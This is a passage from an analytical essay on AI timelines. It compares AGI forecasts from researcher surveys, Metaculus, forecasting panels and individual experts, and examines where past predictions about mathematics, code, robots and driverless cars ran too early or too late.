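This argument is strong against the idea of a model that is already skilled at every job when it is deployed, but weaker against one that can learn after deployment. In his December essay, Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so no company will train a model for each one. A new laboratory assistant has no practice with those slides either, but can learn from the biologist's corrections.

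Reed anticipates this reply, and doubts that automated researchers could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without varied real problems to test it on, which evolution had. But AI companies' customers bring them real work every day, and the companies employ lawyers, accountants and recruiters whose jobs a model could try to learn. Privacy limits how much of this work they can use, and feedback on long jobs is still slow. Reed's objection therefore seems to be a good reason to expect delay, but a weaker reason to think that automated research can't close the gap. Reed himself expects superintelligence to come through gradual use of AI across the economy.

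His view that AI gets good at what it practises has also become harder to defend since he published it in May. Astra has now learned games whose rules it had to discover, though it may have trained on similar ones. In the September discussion, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a future much like the one Reed expects. In it, AI masters everything that people put into a benchmark, but a gap between simulation and reality still keeps it from mastering anything else. Millidge considers this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent.

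Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argues that people might be unable to compete with or control a system trained entirely in a data centre (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This can be true even if Reed is right about most jobs, since a system doesn't need every human skill to be powerful.

### How far away is a better learner?

The third researcher in the September discussion, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten, asked how far today's recipe of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. His question is a reason to doubt the common assumption that once AI is even slightly better than people at research, millions of copies working in parallel will overcome every obstacle. Those copies might spend their time refining a recipe that can't take them much further.

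If a much better learner requires a very different design, small improvements to today's models may never lead to it, and finding that design would take the kind of judgement AI still lacks. But if Byrnes is right that intelligence has a fairly simple core, the right idea might take few resources to test once a person or an AI comes up with it. METR's estimate can't settle this, because it measures how fast Anthropic is improving the kind of model it already has.

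## When is general AI expected, and how good have the forecasts been?

Forecasts of general AI range from next year to the next century, partly because the forecasters are predicting different events. Demis Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI could arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*, his test is to train a model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predict when AI will be able to automate all white-collar work. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks when machines will do every task better and more cheaply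 than people, and its definition is the only one of the three that includes physical work such as mending a roof.

AI Impacts also tells respondents to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them for it. Machines might be able to do the work long before they are used for it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks there is an even chance that more than ten years would then pass before AI actually did half of them.

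A forecast date can also be a median or the single most likely year. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. That was their most likely year, but their medians were later. Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, so he can consistently warn that it may be very close and still expect it to take until the 2030s.

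The survey results in this table come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial site Portfolio. Kokotajlo and Erdil gave their forecasts to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, and Christiano gave his to Patel earlier the same month.

| Forecaster | Event | Date made | Forecast |
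|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | October 2023 | 50% by 2047 |
| The same researchers | Machines can take over every occupation | October 2023 | 50% by 2116 |
| 1,580 AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 50% by 2042 |
| The same researchers | Machines can take over every occupation | December 2024 | 50% by 2098 |
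| Yarrow Bouchard | AGI, which must learn quickly from little data | Late 2025 | Under 0.1% by the end of 2032 |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | AI can automate all white-collar work | November 2026 | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence, if developers don't slow down | November 2026 | About 1 in 3 within a year |
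| Daniel Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | November 2026 | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | The same intelligence explosion | November 2026 | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | November 2026 | Median 2040 |

### What surveyed researchers expect

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds of its survey, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. The year in which the combined forecast reaches 50% for every task was 2061 in the first survey, about 2060 in the second, 2047 in the third and 2042 in the fourth. AI Impacts published the December 2024 results in September 2026, and they don't reflect anything researchers learned in 2025 or 2026.

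The sample also has gaps. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and about 10% answered. The organization thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

A 50% date in these surveys is not the typical researcher's answer. AI Impacts asks half of the respondents for the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. It asks the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years, a wording that tends to produce later dates. It then fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves:

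F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The headline date is the year by which respondents, on average, give the event a 50% probability of having happened. Averaging treats disagreement between people as uncertainty. Suppose half of the respondents were certain of a date in the 2030s and half were certain of a date in the 2090s. The average would reach 50% around 2040 and stay there for half a century, so a few people changing their minds could move the headline date by 50 years.

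The choice of question affects the forecasts even more. The 2024 respondents expected machines to be able to do every occupation 56 years after they could do every task. This is odd because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that the survey asks about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before it asks about all of them, and it is harder to picture a machine replacing a surgeon than to say that machines will do "every task".

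AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the 2023 survey's answers about tasks and occupations, giving a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. It recommends quoting the range from 2048 to 2103 rather than a single year. That seems right, since the same survey gave median dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

In a survey for a 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It is hard to say whether they have been right so far, because much of the progress since then came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which some people would call scaling and others a new method.

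Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a smaller survey that the news site Cybernews carried out in October 2026. Of the 103 researchers surveyed, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. That is lower than the AAAI figure, but the samples and questions differ too much for the difference to be good evidence that opinion has shifted.

### Forecasting platforms and panels

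The forecasting site Metaculus combines probabilities that anyone can enter. Its best-known question on general AI requires one system to pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Because of the model car, a system that excelled only at intellectual tasks would not qualify. In December 2024, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such a system by about 2031, 11 years before the date from AI Impacts' survey that month. Metaculus users choose to take part and may be unusually interested in AI, but they also update their forecasts more often than survey respondents can.

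The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which compares experts' forecasts with those of the public and of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. According to Portfolio, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The median expert still expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

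One LEAP question shows how easily wording can distort a result. The question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* objects that respondents had to choose among these three, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no way to say so.

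The average expert predicted that 23% of LEAP's panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. This is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance. An expert who was certain of moderate progress, but expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would have given the same answer as one who was unsure how fast progress would be. The institute first reported the figure as an ordinary probability and later corrected this.

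The AI Futures Project builds mathematical models of AI progress and revises its dates several times a year. It tracks three milestones:

- An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A "superhuman AI researcher" is one for which a company would give up its whole human research staff.
- A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

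In August 2026, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, all six forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027. The main reason was METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress. In the most aggressive model that Lifland and colleagues used, such a large speed-up had less than a 4% chance.

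A surprise of that size could mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. METR's estimate depends heavily on the method, so it seems reasonable to attribute the surprise partly to each. The group also extended recent trends in several simpler ways, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These dates agree fairly well, but they all assume that recent trends will continue, and several use figures from one company.

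The models also depend on the group's judgement. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had assumed that an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, and he cut this to one year. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were saying in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what task length would be enough, or whether any length would.

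### What a missing kind of learning does to a date

People who think AI lacks something fundamental can still expect AGI soon. In the Cybernews survey, 66% of researchers said that AGI already exists or will within five years, and 52.4% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough. The two figures total 118.4%, so at least 18.4% must have given both answers. Similarly, Hassabis listed continuous learning among the unsolved problems in April 2026, and six months later he moved his predicted date for AGI earlier.

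Bouchard draws the opposite conclusion and gives AGI less than a 1 in 1,000 chance by the end of 2032. An estimate that low requires near-certainty about the argument as well as the technology. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10% chance of AGI by 2032 in that case, that alone gives a 0.5% chance, five times Bouchard's limit. The argument also relied partly on the claim that language models had never produced a correct new idea, which was contradicted within a year.

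People who forecast early dates differ from those who forecast late ones mostly in how they expect AI to gain what it still lacks. Kokotajlo agrees that today's systems need too much data, but he expects this and other limitations to "melt away" soon after AI takes over AI research, which he thinks is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027.

Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says his main disagreement with Kokotajlo is about whether this feedback loop could let AI keep improving itself, with the same chips and about the same real-world data, until it had made perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely within three years. If the loop stalls, better learning will depend on more chips and more data from real work, which both take time to accumulate.

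Some invented numbers show how much this one belief can matter. Suppose two people both see a 60% chance that AI companies will automate their research before 2029. One thinks that automated research would then produce human-like learning in time with 90% probability, and the other says 25%:

0.60 × 0.90 = 54%

0.60 × 0.25 = 15%

These are close to Kokotajlo's and Erdil's actual answers, although the two agree about how AI learns today and how soon it will do the research.

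Erdil has changed his forecast much more than Kokotajlo since their discussion in November 2023. Kokotajlo then expected AI to be able to do nearly all remote jobs in about four years, and Erdil expected it in about 40. Erdil later told Epoch AI that some of his 2023 predictions had been too conservative, especially about mathematics. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he still argued that full automation of remote work was about 30 years away. His median for full automation is now 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. The gap has shrunk from about 36 years to 13, though Erdil's expected wait is still more than ten times as long as Kokotajlo's.

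The next two years will provide little evidence about which forecasters reason better. If no intelligence explosion happens before 2029, a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance will have assigned 80% to the actual outcome, and one who gave it 50% will have assigned 50%. That favours the first forecaster by only 1.6 to 1. An intelligence explosion before then would favour the second by 2.5 to 1.

### Seventy years of early dates

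AI researchers have been promising general intelligence for about as long as the field has existed. In 1958, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. A program settled a minor open problem in algebra, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996, but no program settled a famous one until 2026.

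Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would, within 20 years, be able to do any work a person can do. Two years later, Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be largely solved within a generation.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of human-level AI going back to Turing's time. More than a third predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years later, and experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'. A date about 20 years away is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to make the work exciting but too distant to be checked soon. The researchers who answered in December 2024 gave a date 18 years away on average, so their forecast deserves some of the same suspicion.

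The expected wait for general AI in AI Impacts' surveys fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, unlike a forecast that is always 20 years away. The respondents seem to be reacting to what AI can do, though slowly.

### Too slow on mathematics, code and revenue

Recent forecasts have more often underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions, including his own, with about 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less.

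| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability on METR's tests | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
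| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effect on economic growth and employment | Most forecasters: not large yet | Not large yet |

Todd's forecasts on the first two tests were already higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more.

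The largest error was about mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the researchers' median forecast for AI solving an open problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI's agents resolved a version of one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years early, and the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

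The 2054 date also fits oddly with the survey's forecast of a 50% chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2042. Both could be right, since a machine could be better than every living mathematician and still need 12 years to solve such a problem. But the gap suggests that respondents didn't check their answers for consistency.

Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. Suppose a model scores 2% on a test, and the odds of a right answer double every three months. Its score will be about 4% after three months, 25% after a year and 91% after 27 months. A forecaster who sees the first rise from 2% to 4% and expects two more points every three months will predict 20% at 27 months.

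The older surveys contain similar misses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed researchers, who gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by itself by 2028. Coding agents could do this well before then.

Experts have also kept moving their dates earlier. Anyone who expects to hold an earlier date next year should adopt it now, so good forecasts should move both ways over time. AI Impacts' date has moved earlier in every survey. Hassabis a gave range of five to ten years in December 2025, about 2030 the following May, and 2028 or 2029 that October. This looks like slow adjustment, although a few moves in a row could be chance. He has also admitted that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, so his dates deserve a slight discount. The AI Futures Project has done better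 at revising in both directions, moving its dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

### Too fast on cars, robots and office work

The website AI Forecast Ledger collects prominent predictions about AI and grades them. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 predictions, and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were too early:

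- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should stop training radiologists.
- Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected the first AI agents to "join the workforce" in 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. He had said in 2024 that this would "probably" happen "next year, within two years", as NDTV reports.

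The site looks for the loudest forecasts, which are likely to be the most extreme, so a 20% success rate among them is weak evidence of how accurate forecasters are in general. Todd thinks company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic. He estimates that when they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

Driverless cars were delayed much longer. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in 2012 that ordinary people would have access to them within five years. Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Waymo's cars now carry passengers in several American cities, but most people still can't get a ride in one.

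Robots have also fallen behind forecasts. In January 2025, Musk expected several thousand of Tesla's humanoid robots to be doing useful work by the end of the year. A year later, he said Tesla was not yet using them in its factories in any material way.

Even people who closely follow AI research have sometimes expected too much. Ryan Greenblatt had thought that by August 2025 AI might succeed half the time on METR test tasks that take a person eight hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported faster progress than in earlier years but no very large jumps. The length of task that AI could complete half the time was doubling about every 135 days. GPT-5 had reached a little over two hours, so at that rate eight hours was about eight months away.

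*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, but not by much. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that its numerical measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 75%, progress that the scenario predicted would take 12 months takes 16. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

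Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such scorecards hide the most important error. Tests like METR's use tasks that a program can grade, which favours tidy problems over messy everyday work. OpenAI and Google have released figures on what AI does inside their companies. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. If Naam is right, a forecast that is correct about every benchmark can still predict AI's effects on jobs too early.

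### Do the mistakes follow a pattern?

The forecasts that underestimated the speed of progress were mostly about mathematics, programming and test scores, while those that overestimated it were mostly about driving, robots and whole jobs. This matches Patel's distinction between tasks that a developer can check and restart thousands of times and tasks that happen once in the real world.

But many of the early dates came from executives with products to sell, and many of the late ones came from surveys and panels. The pattern could therefore reflect who made the forecasts more than what they were forecasting.

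AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked one group of researchers about many tasks. They expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and language models could do this by 2023. They expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics contest, and it took nine. But they also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker in under six years, and after ten years robots still can't. The same researchers predicted success far too late in mathematics and too early in laundry, which is good evidence that the type of task affects forecast errors.

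Radiology fits this pattern less neatly. Radiologists read scans on a screen, and there is often a checkable answer, so AI should have mastered the task early, and on some narrow tests it did. Hinton's forecast was wrong because he treated reading scans as the whole job, but radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the result. Revenue doesn't fit the pattern either, because customers have paid for AI sooner than almost anyone expected, even though it can't yet do most of their jobs. This suggests that help with part of a job is worth more than forecasters assumed.

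This pattern affects some AGI dates far more than others. If AGI means doing every task, it arrives only with the last one:

T_all = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Tᵢ is the date when machines can do task i, and T_all is the date when they can do every task. Solving a Millennium Prize problem 28 years early doesn't directly bring T_all forward if laundry, or something harder, comes last. It could do so indirectly if AI that is good at mathematics and programming speeds up research on everything else. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about this. Forecasters who define AGI as the ability to do white-collar work or AI research leave out many of the tasks for which past forecasts were too early.

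Erdil's predictions for 2027 include AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and AI that can control robots to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.
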